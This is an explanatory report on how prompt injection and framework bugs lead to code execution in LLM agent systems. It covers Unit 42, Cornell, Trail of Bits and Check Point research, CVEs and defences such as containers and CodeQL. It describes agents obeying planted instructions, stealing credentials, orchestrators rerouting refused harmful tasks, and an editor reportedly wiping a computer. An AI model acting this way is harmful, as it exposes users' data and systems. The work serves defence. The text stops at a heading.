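An operating system runs every program under an account, which has permission to read some files, change others and open network connections. A program that the executor starts normally runs under the executor's account. The operating system has no record of the chat, so it treats a program that a visitor requested exactly like one that the owner wrote. When an outsider gets a computer to run code they chose, security researchers call it remote code execution. Printing "pineapple" for a visitor the owner never meant to serve is a harmless example.

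### What the program can reach

If the site's owner has switched Docker off, the programs run directly on the server under the website's own account. A program can read every file the website can read, probably including the site's source code, its configuration and the spreadsheets other visitors have uploaded. It can also change or delete any file the website has permission to change.

The program can also read environment variables, which are named values that a program receives from the program that started it. Developers often store passwords and keys to paid services there, because a key in the source code can easily end up in a public repository. The executor normally passes the same variables to the programs it runs. A visitor who obtained the site's key to a language model could run up the owner's bill, and a stolen database password would probably do more harm.

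Many companies have internal servers that a firewall hides from outsiders. Some of these servers don't ask for a password, since only the company's own machines can connect to them. A program on the site's server is already behind the firewall, so it can connect too. Sometimes an attacker can reach internal servers without running any code. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built an assistant with a tool for reading news pages and used it to fetch content from a private server. This worked because the tool had unrestricted network access.

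Other users' data may be the most valuable thing an attacker can reach. LangGraph, an agent framework, saves an agent's progress so that it can resume later. According to the security company Check Point, someone who can run code on a LangGraph server gets the keys for the language model, every conversation the agent has had, and any customer records, support tickets or billing details it has handled. By contrast, an injection that only changes replies would normally affect one conversation.

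Ending the chat removes an injection from the conversation, but it doesn't undo what a program did to the server. A program could add a user account or schedule another program to run every night, and the attacker would still have access after the owner repaired the chatbot. An owner who discovers this can't easily tell what else has changed. The safest course is usually to rebuild the server and replace every key that was on it.

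Even a program that doesn't touch any files can do damage. It can use up the processor and memory until the site stops working, or mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense.

### What a container leaves within reach

Running the same programs in a Docker container prevents most of this. A program in a container can read the container's files instead of the server's, and it receives only the environment variables passed to it. When AutoGen switched to Docker, Microsoft explained that it also shut the container down after each run. A program scheduled to run every night inside that container would therefore never run.

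But the site still has to give the program the visitor's spreadsheet, and sites often do this by sharing a folder between the server and the container. In Unit 42's assistant, one agent drew charts by running Python in a container with a shared folder. The researchers got it to search the folder for credentials and return them. The mistake was sharing a folder that contained credentials; the container itself worked as intended. The model can easily find the folder because developers often put its location in the agent's instructions or the tool's description. Most leading models have safeguards against printing passwords, but Unit 42 worked around them.

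Containers often have network access too. On a rented cloud server, this can include access to the metadata service, an internal address where programs can look up information about the server. That information includes an access token, which works like a temporary password for other cloud services. Unit 42 obtained the token from inside the container. An attacker with the token could use those services as the server, without needing the container any more. The possible damage depends on the permissions the owner gave the server, which needs very few if it only draws charts.

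Cutting off the network would block access to the metadata service but wouldn't protect the shared folder from a visitor, because the program's output returns through the chat. If the visitor is the attacker, they can read the stolen data there. The risk is small if the folder contains only that visitor's own spreadsheet.

Containers on one server also share its kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in the kernel, or a privilege the container didn't need, can let a program escape its container. Unit 42 says the default container settings in agent frameworks are often too weak and recommends removing unneeded privileges.

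### When an attacker persuades the model

In some published cases, an attacker persuaded the model to write or run something harmful. In others, the framework had an unsafe default, or the attacker used the model to reach an ordinary software bug. Making a model harder to persuade does little about unsafe defaults or bugs.

Unit 42 mostly used persuasion. It built two versions of its investment advice assistant, one with AutoGen and the other with CrewAI, a competing open-source framework. Both had the same instructions, language models and tools. An orchestrator passed the user's requests to a news agent or a stock agent. The news agent could search and read the web. The stock agent could look up share prices, use a database of customers' portfolios and run Python.

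The researchers then tried nine attacks, each at the start of a new session. Three obtained the assistant's list of agents, the agents' instructions and the descriptions of their tools. One reached the private server, and two used Python to obtain the credentials and the access token. Another two extracted customers' transactions from the database. In the last attack, a malicious web page made the assistant send the user's conversation history to an outsider.

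All nine attacks worked on both versions, although Unit 42 had to adapt some of the wording to how each framework passes tasks between agents. Unit 42 concludes that the weaknesses come from the models, the tools and how developers configure them, and that neither framework is vulnerable in itself. The experiment supports the part about tools and configuration quite well. An owner who switches frameworks but keeps the same tools and instructions should expect the same problems. But an experiment with one application can't show that the frameworks themselves are free of vulnerabilities, and researchers later found serious flaws in CrewAI's own code. Unit 42 gives no success rates, so its results show that the attacks are possible but not how reliably they work.

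Liu and colleagues measured how often hidden instructions in coding-rule files succeeded. They used five open-source projects, written in languages such as TypeScript, Python and C++, and added one hidden instruction at a time to a rules file. The 314 instructions came from Atomic Red Team, a public library of commands for testing security software, and covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods that real attackers have used. The researchers removed words such as "steal" from the descriptions because they might have helped the model detect the attack.

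For each of the 2,826 tests, a script opened the editor, asked it to refactor the project (reorganise the code without changing what it does), and recorded the commands it ran in the three minutes allowed. Another program then decided whether those commands matched the attack. Two of the researchers checked 339 results by hand and found the program 99.1% accurate. They also found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had done everything intended, so the success rates include some attacks that stopped partway.

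On the TypeScript project, Cursor ran the attacker's commands in 83.4% of tests when it chose the language model itself. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was 73.9% in Cursor and 41.1% in GitHub Copilot. (The paper also gives 76.8% for Gemini in Cursor, but 73.9% fits its breakdown of the failures.) With Claude 4 Sonnet, the rate was 69.1% in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. The editors' own instructions or safeguards may explain why the same model was safer in Copilot, but the researchers had no access to the editors' internal logs.

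The next table gives averages across all five projects for Cursor with automatic model selection. It leaves out four smaller or more technical categories.

| Aim of the hidden instruction | Instructions per project | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Explore the computer and its files | 56 | 91.1% |
| Damage or disrupt the system | 20 | 83.0% |
| Gather data | 20 | 77.0% |
| Gain higher permissions | 38 | 71.5% |
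| Obtain passwords or keys | 39 | 68.2% |
| Keep access for later | 37 | 62.7% |
| Send data out | 9 | 55.6% |

Attempts to explore the system succeeded most often, perhaps because coding assistants routinely list files and check settings. The figure for sending data out is rough because it is based on only nine instructions. More than half of the attempts to keep access succeeded, and these are the ones whose effects can outlast the chat.

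The wording of the developer's own request made little difference. In a smaller test with 20 attacks, between 15 and 19 succeeded under each of five requests, including requests that didn't mention the rules file. The framing of the hidden instruction mattered much more. Under two of the five framings, the editor carried out at most one of the 20 attacks. The high success rates therefore apply to instructions that the researchers had worded with some care, and the models of 2025 did not obey every instruction they found in a file.

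All of these tests ran with automatic execution on, but asking the developer to approve each terminal command may not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues also tested a hidden instruction that told the editor to put the harmful command in the project's source code. In 277 of 314 tests, or 88.2%, the resulting program contained the harmful pattern. A developer who carefully approves every terminal command may still run that program, because running the project is an ordinary part of the work. The same could happen to a visitor who downloads a program from the data-analysis site and runs it at home.

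Approval prompts can also come too late. Liu and colleagues point to two flaws, which the vendors of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot have acknowledged, that let an attacker's commands run before the editor had asked whether the developer trusted the project. The flaws are CVE-2025-65099 and CVE-2025-62222 in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. An editor with these permissions can do harm even without an attacker. Users on Cursor's forum have reported that Cursor tried to wipe a computer during normal use.

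### When the default is unsafe

The default setting for where code runs can determine how much damage a successful injection does. Before version 0.2.8, released in January 2024, AutoGen ran the model's code wherever AutoGen itself was running, unless the developer chose otherwise. Microsoft acknowledged that new users in particular could easily overlook the risk. Version 0.2.8 made Docker the default, which protected people who had never thought about the setting, but not those who turned Docker off to get rid of an error.

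In October 2024, the security company Snyk published an advisory, *Arbitrary Code Execution Affecting autogen package*, about another default, which affected whether an agent could run code at all. In autogen versions before 0.3.0b1, `code_execution_config` defaulted to None instead of False, so an agent might have been able to run code even though its developer had never asked for that.

Snyk recommends upgrading to 0.3.0b1 or later. Even after the upgrade, UserProxyAgent in AG2 Classic has code execution on by default. The advisory has no CVE number, so developers who search only the CVE catalogue won't find it.

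CrewAI's Code Interpreter Tool was supposed to run Python in a Docker container. When it couldn't reach Docker, it fell back by default to SandboxPython, a restricted form of Python that blocks certain modules. The list of blocked modules didn't include ctypes, which lets Python programs call functions written in C. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026), this gap let an attacker who could influence the agent, by direct or indirect prompt injection, run code outside the restrictions.

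This is partly an ordinary bug, because somebody left a module off the list of forbidden ones. But such a list has to include every dangerous module, and the fallback silently made the site's safety depend on it. AutoGen stops with an error in the same situation, which is more annoying for the developer but much safer.

CVE-2026-2275 covers the missing module, and CVE-2026-2287 covers the switch away from Docker. CERT says that CrewAI didn't properly check whether Docker was still running. CrewAI replied that the tool checked before every run and that its documentation described the fallback. Both statements could be true, since a check before each run doesn't help if the tool then continues with weaker protection. CrewAI accepted that the switch was silent and that users might expect Docker's isolation throughout.

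The flaw affected only agents with the tool, which developers could add directly or by switching on `allow_code_execution`. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2275* (2026), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.6 out of 10.

CERT notified CrewAI on 5 January 2026 and published its note on 30 March. CrewAI first planned to block ctypes and consider an option to stop when Docker was missing. By 20 May it had removed the whole tool, deprecated `allow_code_execution` and told developers to use a separate sandbox service. CrewAI says its current releases fix all four flaws in the note. The note still includes an older statement that no complete patch exists, which the May statement appears to supersede.

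### When the model leads to an ordinary bug

The two remaining flaws in CERT's note are familiar from ordinary web software. One CrewAI tool opened data files without checking their location, so an attacker could read other files on the server (CVE-2026-2285). CrewAI's search tools accepted web addresses without checking them properly, so an attacker could obtain content from internal and cloud services (CVE-2026-2286). CrewAI's fix checks file locations and addresses in more than 20 tools, but a developer can switch off the file check with an environment variable.

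In a normal web application, a programmer usually knows which text came from a visitor and checks it before using it as a file name. With an agent, the model writes the file name. If a visitor controls what the model writes, that name is as untrustworthy as anything typed into the text box, even though it can look like something the program generated itself.

One tool in Unit 42's assistant looked up transactions by number without checking whether they belonged to the person asking. A user could type another customer's transaction number and receive the details. The request contained no injection and looked exactly like a legitimate one, so a filter would not have caught it. The tool needs an access check, but the only defence Unit 42 recommends for this attack is scanning the tool for vulnerabilities.

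Microsoft's security researchers found the same pattern in Semantic Kernel, one of the company's own agent frameworks, and published their results on 7 May 2026 (AuthorityGate, 2026). Vulners' *When prompts become shells* names the two flaws. CVE-2026-26030 was in the In-Memory Vector Store, which holds searchable data in the program's memory. CVE-2026-25592 allowed arbitrary file writes through the SessionsPythonPlugin plug-in. An attacker who can write any file can often run code too, by putting a program where the computer will later start it.

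According to Microsoft, as reposted by RedGem, the agent in one of the demonstrations "simply did what it was designed to do" when it interpreted a request, chose a tool and passed parameters to the tool's code. Microsoft told customers to patch affected agents and investigate whether anyone had already exploited them.

In a later post in the same series, Microsoft described AutoJack, its name for a chain of flaws in AutoGen Studio. AutoGen Studio is a graphical interface for building and trying out AutoGen agents. It can start other programs that supply agents with tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It accepted requests to start these programs over a connection meant only for the developer's own computer.

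The connection accepted requests from web pages only if they came from the same computer. This rule stops a malicious page in the developer's normal browser, because the browser reports which site the page came from. According to Microsoft, the rule didn't stop a page that an agent had opened in its own browser on that computer. The login check skipped this connection because the design left the check to a later piece of code, which nobody had written. AutoGen Studio also started whatever program the request named, even if it had nothing to do with tools.

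Together, these mistakes let a web page start a program under the developer's account as soon as an agent opened the page. Microsoft demonstrated this with the Windows calculator and an agent that summarised web pages. An attacker might use a prompt injection to send the agent to the page, but a user could also ask for a summary of it. A script in the page then started the program. The model didn't write any code, and the attack would have worked even if the model had ignored every instruction on the page.

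The maintainers fixed AutoGen Studio in commit b047730. The server now stores the program's details beforehand instead of reading them from the connection request, and the login check covers the MCP routes.

It is less clear who had the vulnerable code. Developers were exposed if they built AutoGen Studio from its public source code after the MCP feature was added and before the fix. Most people install it with pip, a program that downloads packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI). Microsoft's post says no PyPI release ever contained the flaw. Microsoft downloaded version 0.4.2.2, then the current release, and searched all 55 Python files without finding the vulnerable connection. But the post also describes the faulty login check as part of the version on PyPI, which contradicts the search.

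The search is better evidence than an isolated sentence, and it settles the question for version 0.4.2.2, though not for pre-release packages, which pip normally installs only on request. Microsoft's general statement would cover pre-releases too, although the check it describes doesn't include them. Anyone who installed a pre-release of AutoGen Studio should see whether its `web/routes` folder contains `mcp.py` and, if so, check that the code includes the fix.

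Sometimes the attacker doesn't have to go through the model. LangGraph had an SQL injection flaw in the function that looks up an agent's saved states. Check Point found that an attacker could use it to make the database return data the attacker chose. When LangGraph converted this data back into Python objects, a second flaw let the data run as code on the server. This conversion, called deserialization, has caused security problems for decades.

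The attack worked only if the application let users control the search filter and stored its states in SQLite or Redis, two common databases. It didn't affect the hosted service run by LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, because that service uses a different database. The three flaws are CVE-2025-67644, CVE-2026-28277 and CVE-2026-27022. The fixes are in version 3.0.1 of LangGraph's SQLite package, version 1.0.10 of LangGraph itself and version 1.0.2 of its Redis package. LangGraph had about 46.5 million downloads in the month before Check Point's post, though one developer or automated system can download it many times.

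Check Point presented a wider set of flaws at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Forkast's *When the Framework Itself Becomes the Attack Surface* (2026) lists the talk as "No Tools Required: Post-Injection Exploitation Across AI Agent Frameworks", on 5 August 2026. Shahar Tal, one of the two speakers, describes the research in Claroty's podcast episode *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*. The researchers reported 21 findings, 12 of which received CVE numbers. The podcast names LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's ADK among the frameworks. Yarden Porat, who did most of the work, also reported the four CrewAI flaws in CERT's note, so some of the 12 flaws with CVE numbers were probably already public.

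In LangChain, the researchers asked an agent to call a tool with certain parameters. The request looked innocent, and Tal says a prompt injection filter wouldn't necessarily have blocked it. But when LangChain later reloaded the agent's saved memory, it created a Python object the attacker had chosen, which led to remote code execution. The attack didn't require any particular tool, so the bug in the framework could let an attacker run code even through an agent without a code executor.

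CrewAI had a similar problem with PDF files. Its developers used an existing library to extract text from documents, and according to Tal they probably didn't realise that it also processed the images, fonts and compressed data. A flaw in the library, which Tal dates to 2005, let an attacker exploit the agent by getting it to read a malicious PDF. On the data-analysis site, a visitor could upload such a file with a harmless question.

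Tal expects many agent failures this year but thinks that "very few of them will be the model's fault", because the models' defences have become fairly reliable. Tal's team was looking for bugs in frameworks, so the number it found doesn't measure how often persuasion works. Most of the bugs were easy to fix because the cause was a missing check or a wrong calculation. Microsoft went further and redesigned how its Agent Framework, then in pre-release, saves and reloads data.

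Isolation can also have bugs. The researchers examined Cloudflare Workers too, which runs many customers' programs on shared machines and keeps them apart. Cloudflare's tool for running code written by agents depends on it. According to Tal, a customer's program could break through the separation and obtain the secrets of other customers on the same machine. Cloudflare confirmed two critical flaws, paid a reward and fixed them in June 2026. It published no CVE number or advisory, so people who had downloaded the underlying software to run themselves and kept the January version would have received no warning.

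## What changes when several agents pass messages to each other?

Suppose the owner of the data-analysis site replaces the two-agent chat with a team of four. One agent reads and summarises uploaded files, a code writer writes programs, a code executor runs them, and an orchestrator decides which of the others acts next. A visitor uploads a supplier's spreadsheet and asks for a summary. One cell contains a request for a Python program that prints "pineapple".

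The reading agent reports the request as a task that the file still needs done. The orchestrator trusts the report as another agent's work and assigns the task to the code writer, so text that a stranger put in a cell reaches the code writer as an instruction from the orchestrator. The executor then runs the resulting code.

### How a request gains authority on the way

Each message in such a team can have a label with its sender's name, and here every label would be correct. The report's label names the reading agent, which did write it, but doesn't show that one sentence came from a supplier. Summarising makes this worse, because the agent puts the supplier's request into its own words, which removes any odd phrasing that might have looked suspicious.

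*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out that traditional distributed systems rarely interpret arbitrary text from a peer as new policy. A payroll server that receives an employee's name just stores it, but a language model may act on any sentence in its input.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this change of standing "boundary laundering". They demonstrated it with three agents and a database of job applicants. The user asked the orchestrator to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the applicants. A database agent fetched the records, the orchestrator summarized them, and a notification agent sent the summary to Julie. The notification agent also emailed the summary to an outsider, because the researchers had planted a request for this in the database.

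Each of the three agents had a defence called CaMeL, which prevents the model that plans an agent's actions from seeing untrusted data. The defence worked in the database agent and the orchestrator, whose plans were the same with and without the injection. But the orchestrator's program pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's instructions. Its planning model therefore treated the planted request as an order, and the system leaked the data even though each agent was secure individually.

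### When the message is an error report

Agents send each other content, such as a summary or a list of prices. They also send status reports, for example that a page wouldn't load, a file needs converting, or the second step is finished. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) call these reports metadata, to distinguish them from the data the agents are working on.

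False content may lead to a wrong answer, while a false status report can change which agent runs next, because the orchestrator uses these reports to choose. For example, if a file is reported to need converting, it makes sense to call an agent that can write and run a conversion program. Content and status reports usually arrive in the same message, in ordinary sentences, and a file can contain a sentence that looks like an error report.

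Even a real error message can contain text from an outsider. If a Python program tries to convert a cell to a number and the cell contains "pineapple", the error message includes that word. In AutoGen's two-agent chat, the executor sends the error to the code writer, whose example prompt calls the executor "the user" and instructs the model to fix errors. So text that a supplier wrote in a cell can reach the model in a message that appears to come from the user and that the model is supposed to act on. A single word is harmless there, but a cell can hold longer text that could do harm.

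### The confused deputy and control-flow hijacking

The idea of a trusted program being tricked into misusing its permissions is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output.

The compiler also updated the company's billing file, which customers had no permission to change. According to University of Texas lecture slides, also called *The Confused Deputy*, a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to that file. It was, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

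The compiler had permissions from both the customer and the company, and the check didn't cover whose permission the compiler was using for which file. An orchestrator is in much the same position. Neither the supplier nor the reading agent can run anything on the site's server, but the orchestrator can call the executor, so a request that the orchestrator accepts also gets the executor's permissions.

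Control-flow hijacking changes which agents the system calls and in what order. In conventional software, a programmer sets the possible orders in advance, but in many agent teams a language model chooses the next agent after reading the conversation, so text in the conversation can affect the choice. The supplier's cell is an ordinary injection if it only puts pineapples into the summary, but it hijacks the control flow if it makes the orchestrator call the executor when the visitor asked only for a summary. Paul and Nandy found that attacks on the orchestrator had the highest impact per success of any category they tested.

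AutoGen's two-agent chat has no such choice for an attacker to hijack, because every reply from the code writer goes to the executor. This makes the chat easier to analyse but not much safer.

### The Cornell experiments

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, of Cornell Tech, measured how often control-flow hijacking leads to code execution. They tested three open-source agent frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with five orchestrators in total, three of them from AutoGen. They used four language models, all now old, including GPT-4o and two from Google's Gemini 1.5 family. They ran each variant of the attack ten times, so the success rate for a single variant can only be a multiple of 10%.

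In the main attack, an honest user asked the system to work with a local file or web page that the researchers had prepared. An agent with permission to read files, for example, would find a forged error and report it to the orchestrator, which would then try to solve the problem using the agent that could run code. According to the paper, the most serious attacks ran arbitrary malicious code on the user's device or stole data from the user's container.

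The second version of the paper has a mistake in its summary of the AutoGen results. It lists the three orchestrators' average success rates for web redirects as 58%, 64% and 58%, but the detailed results for each model average 67%, 70% and 77% for web redirects and 58%, 64% and 58% for local files. The two sets of averages appear to be swapped.

| AutoGen orchestrator | Local files | Web redirects |
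|---|---|---|
| First listed | 58% | 67% |
| Second listed | 64% | 70% |
| Third listed | 58% | 77% |

The discrepancy is smaller for MetaGPT, where the summary gives 45% but the detailed web results average 48.5%. Neither error changes the main finding, but anyone who relies on the summary would wrongly conclude that local files were the more dangerous route into AutoGen. Web redirects worked better with all three orchestrators.

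In one of the simpler tests that the researchers ran for comparison, the user plainly asked for malicious code. The result of that test is the most relevant one for the owner of a site with a text box.

| Model | Refused | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 0% |
| The two Gemini 1.5 models | 0% | 37% to 41% |

GPT-4o neither refused nor succeeded in the other 28% of runs. The Gemini models failed in about 60% of theirs, but they never refused, so the failures must have had another cause, such as a program that didn't work. An owner who saw only the success rates might have mistaken these failures for refusals. A more capable model that refused no more often would presumably have succeeded more often.

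AutoGen's average hijacking rates of 58% to 77% are all higher than the rates for plain requests to these three models. This supports the paper's claim that hijacking can succeed even when the individual agents resist direct injection. But the main attack came through files and web pages, while the opening message came from an honest user. The high rates therefore apply to a visitor who uploads someone else's spreadsheet or gives the assistant a link. They don't measure what happens when the visitor types the attack into the first message. The plain request is the closest test of that. A visitor who uploads a file they prepared can attack through either the file or the message.

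### Why one refusal didn't protect the system

In some of the Cornell runs, the attack succeeded even though an agent recognised the text as unsafe. The orchestrator receives a refusal as an ordinary message saying that the agent couldn't do the job, and it usually responds to a failed step by trying a different one. Unless the developer has written code that ends the task after a refusal, the orchestrator can give the same job to another agent.

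Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*. Their harmful requests came directly from the user, so their study is closer to the initiating chat. In one LangGraph run, an agent refused the task and returned control to the orchestrator, which passed the task to another agent that completed it. In a run with Magentic-One, a ready-made team built on AutoGen, the orchestrator recognised the harmful intent but gave the next agent only a small step of the task. That agent, which couldn't see the purpose, carried out the step.

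The researchers used another language model to classify what happened in each run. On RedCode, a set of requests to execute risky code, some part of Magentic-One refused or gave a warning in about 21% of runs, but the system carried on anyway in two-fifths of those. In LangGraph, agents refused or warned in 19% of runs, and the system carried on in only 7% of those. So it is possible to build a multi-agent system that usually stops when an agent objects. The bigger problem was that no agent objected in roughly 80% of runs on either system.

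Splitting work among agents doesn't always make a system less safe. The next table shows how often each design fully completed harmful tasks from RedCode and from AgentHarm, a broader collection of harmful requests. Every agent used GPT-4o. The table omits one design, built with OpenAI's framework, because its AgentHarm figures add up to more than 100%.

| Design | RedCode | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|
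| One agent | 62.5% | 57.3% |
| Magentic-One, with an orchestrator | 83.7% | 29.0% |
| LangGraph, with an orchestrator | 52.8% | 19.0% |
| LangGraph, without an orchestrator | 24.5% | 27.6% |
| Swarm, without an orchestrator | 73.0% | 65.9% |

On AgentHarm, both designs with an orchestrator did much better than a single agent, because the tasks were openly harmful and these systems often refused them at the planning step. On RedCode, Magentic-One did much worse than a single agent. LangGraph without an orchestrator completed the harmful task in only 24.5% of runs, but it tried and failed in another 40.7%. An owner can't predict much from the number of agents, and should test the design with the kind of request it will receive.

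A model may also treat the same request differently depending on who seems to be asking. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models from mid-2025 or earlier in agents with terminal access. Instructions to install malware came from the user, a retrieved document, or a second agent that had read the document. Seventeen models installed it at least once when the user gave the instructions, 15 when the document contained them, and all 18 when the other agent passed them on. Llama 4 refused the instructions from the user and the document but followed them when they came from the other agent.

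The researchers called a model vulnerable if it failed even once in up to 18 runs, so "100%" means that every model failed at least once. They attribute the difference to trust between agents, but the agent that received the request had the sole task of executing other agents' instructions. The models may have complied because of that task rather than out of trust. An agent working with a code executor on a real site would probably have a similar task, so the distinction matters more to researchers than to the site's owner.

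### Shared memory and loops

Trail of Bits built a series of demonstrations with Google's Agent Development Kit, starting with a copy of the Cornell set-up. In that first demonstration, a user asks for a summary of a web page, the orchestrator sends a web agent to read it, and the page's contents lead the web agent to call a code agent. The later demonstrations add features that a developer might want for legitimate reasons.

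Memory is one such feature. In the demonstration with the page about birds, an injection saved in one request led to code execution in another. Trail of Bits extended this to private data. Between the two requests, the user had the web agent read a page of medical records, which stayed in its context. The page about birds now contained an unfinished program. The web agent completed it with the medical records and passed it to the code agent, which sent the records to an outsider. A sandbox that protected the server's files wouldn't have helped, because the web agent had put the private data in the program. Blocking the code agent's network access would have stopped this route.

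Agents that share a memory or a folder can influence each other without exchanging messages, so a check on messages would miss this. An agent that reads a note containing injected instructions may also be unable to tell which agent wrote it, or why.

In another demonstration, the code agent could publish web pages and the web agent could read them. The user asked for a summary of a page that contained a program. The web agent passed the program to the code agent, which ran it and thereby published a second page. The code agent then asked the web agent to visit the second page, and the web agent saved a false user preference from it. When the user later asked about birds, the system followed the saved preference and ran the code on the second page too. Because that page was on the system's own server, a filter that trusted internal pages would have let the harmful text through.

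The two-agent chat is also a loop, though a much smaller one, and the executor's replies can bring in new text long after the first message. The site's owner therefore can't find all the untrusted text by checking only the first message.

Trail of Bits demonstrates that these routes exist but gives no success rates. More recently, *Bad Memory* (2026) planted instructions in the files that assistants use as memory and tested their effect over several sessions. The attacks succeeded in an average of 23.3% of trials with GPT-5.2 and 40.0% with GPT-5.5, though each setting had only ten trials. In a test of unauthorised tool use, GPT-5.2 never carried out the attack, but it failed to recognise the planted text as malicious and moved it to a different file. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 warned the user about the suspicious rule.

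### Do newer models still fall for it?

No one seems to have repeated the Cornell experiments with 2026 models and published the results, and the old success rates almost certainly don't apply to them. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) tested the same fixed injection on several models. In tool-use tasks, it succeeded 43.6% of the time with GPT-4o, one of the Cornell models, and 0.0% with GPT-5.6. In coding tasks, the rates were 19.0% for GPT-5-mini, 12.2% for GPT-5.4 and 0.6% for GPT-5.6. An owner who uses a smaller or slightly older model to save money may therefore lose much of the improvement.

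Peters-Gill and colleagues tested teams of agents, each with an orchestrator and two to four specialists, on 949 cases per model. Without the CaMeL defence, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1, 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and 0.0% with GPT-5.5. The rate was also low, at 2.1%, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a much weaker model, but it completed only 27.8% of its ordinary tasks, so it may not have been capable enough to carry out the attacker's tasks either. Claude Fable 5 refused more than half of the harmless tasks, possibly because it recognised the benchmark.

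The attacks in this benchmark didn't adapt to the model, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's score as general immunity. The tasks involved email, banking, chat and travel bookings, and none tested whether a team of agents could be led to run harmful code.

There is little recent evidence on text typed by a user. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports mostly failed attempts to get agents in a group chat to reveal a secret. In one case, an agent revealed the secret but the two others didn't repeat it. In a separate system with a root agent and sub-agents, one prompt failed in all five trials, but it succeeded in three out of five when it was repeated up to 15 times within a trial. Limiting how often a user can try might therefore help somewhat, though five trials are too few to be sure.

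*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) is the closest thing to a modern version of the Cornell study. Wang and Mannby asked Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, questions about fictional events recorded in a folder of files. One or more of the files were forgeries, with clues that a careful reader could notice, such as a missing reference number. Forged records without instructions often worked, but explicit instructions to the reader failed everywhere the researchers tried them.

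When Claude Opus 5 searched the folder itself, it accepted the most elaborate forgery on 1 of 180 questions. It accepted the forgery on 75 when Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, searched the folder and reported back, and on none when a second copy of Opus 5 did so. Codex showed the same pattern with a different forgery. It accepted the forged answer on 0 of 180 questions when the main model read the files, 44 when a weaker model read them, and 1 when an equally strong model did.

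In Claude Code, Wang and Mannby could see what Haiku, the weaker model, had passed on to Opus 5. Opus 5 had noticed the missing reference number in all 180 cases when it read the files itself, but Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96. Even in those 96 cases, Opus 5 gave the forged answer 21 times. Detail lost in the summaries seems to explain much of the problem but not all of it.

Delegation made a difference only when the stronger model could have caught the forgery. After the researchers removed the clues from a simpler forgery, Opus 5 accepted it in 175 of 180 cases with no weaker model involved. The experiment also forced Claude Code to delegate by removing the main model's file tools, so the rates don't show how often this would happen in normal use.

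All of these failures were wrong answers to questions, and no harmful program ran. The attack didn't transfer to a code repository, where an agent could check a claim with a quick search. But on the data-analysis site, the code writer may base its next program on a report it can't check. If the reading agent wrongly reports that a spreadsheet needs converting, the code writer may produce a conversion program even if nothing in the message looks like an order.

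## How can the path from user input to code execution be found before release?

The owner of the data-analysis site could read the source code and follow the visitor's question, function by function, from the text box to the code executor. That works for a twenty-line example but is slow and unreliable in a large application. Static analysis tools, which examine source code without running it, can do part of this work through taint tracking, which means following untrusted data through a program to see whether it reaches a sensitive operation.

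### Sources, sinks and sanitisers

A source is a place where untrusted data enters the program, such as a web request. A sink is an operation where that data could do harm, such as a database query. A sanitiser is a step between them that makes the data safe for that sink. The tool reports every path it finds from a source to a sink without a sanitiser in between.

The tool has to use taint tracking, which keeps following data after the program changes it. In *Must Learn CodeQL*, Trent (2026) contrasts this with pure data flow, which tracks a value only while it stays the same. If a program puts "Hello" in front of a visitor's name, pure data flow stops tracking the name, but taint tracking continues because the visitor still influences the result.

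On the data-analysis site, the source is the web request containing the visitor's question. The application might add a sentence about the uploaded spreadsheet, which doesn't remove the taint, and then pass everything to `initiate_chat` as the first message. The operation that can do damage comes later, when the executor runs the code writer's reply, but a rule could treat the first message as the sink.

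A weather site's sanitiser could accept only text that matches a fixed list of cities, so no instruction would get through. The data-analysis site can't do this, because its visitors have to ask questions in their own words. An accurate tool will therefore always report a path from user input to code execution on this site, and the owner has to make that execution less dangerous.

### GitHub's two queries

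CodeQL is GitHub's static analysis engine, and its rules are called queries. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.24.1 improves Maven private registry support and improves query accuracy* (2026) introduced an experimental prompt injection query for Python in February. In July, GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0* (2026) introduced `js/system-prompt-injection`, a query for JavaScript and TypeScript that looks for user-controlled text in a system prompt or tool description.

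GitHub rates this query's precision as high, meaning its alerts should usually be right, and its security severity as 7.8 out of 10. It files the query under CWE-1427 and includes it in the default set for JavaScript. If user input must influence a system prompt, GitHub recommends checking it against a fixed list of permitted values.

A separate query looks for untrusted text in user messages. *[Javascript] Prompt Injection queries* (BazookaMusic, 2026), pull request (proposed code change) 21953 to CodeQL, explains why the queries are split. The developer is supposed to control the system prompt, so a visitor's text there is a good sign of a vulnerability, but the developer may have intended a visitor's text to appear in a user message. The user-prompt query therefore has low precision and stays out of the default query sets. It is still useful to a developer who wants to see everything that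 flows into a prompt, which can include data that nobody had thought of as user input.

The user-prompt query treats user messages as safe if the application sends them through OpenAI's guardrails library, although BazookaMusic acknowledges that the guardrail might be misconfigured or irrelevant to a given attack. The system-prompt query doesn't make this exception, because a guardrail can give different results on different runs. The same problem affects user messages on a site that runs code, so the lack of an alert doesn't show that the site is safe.

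### What the Python test found

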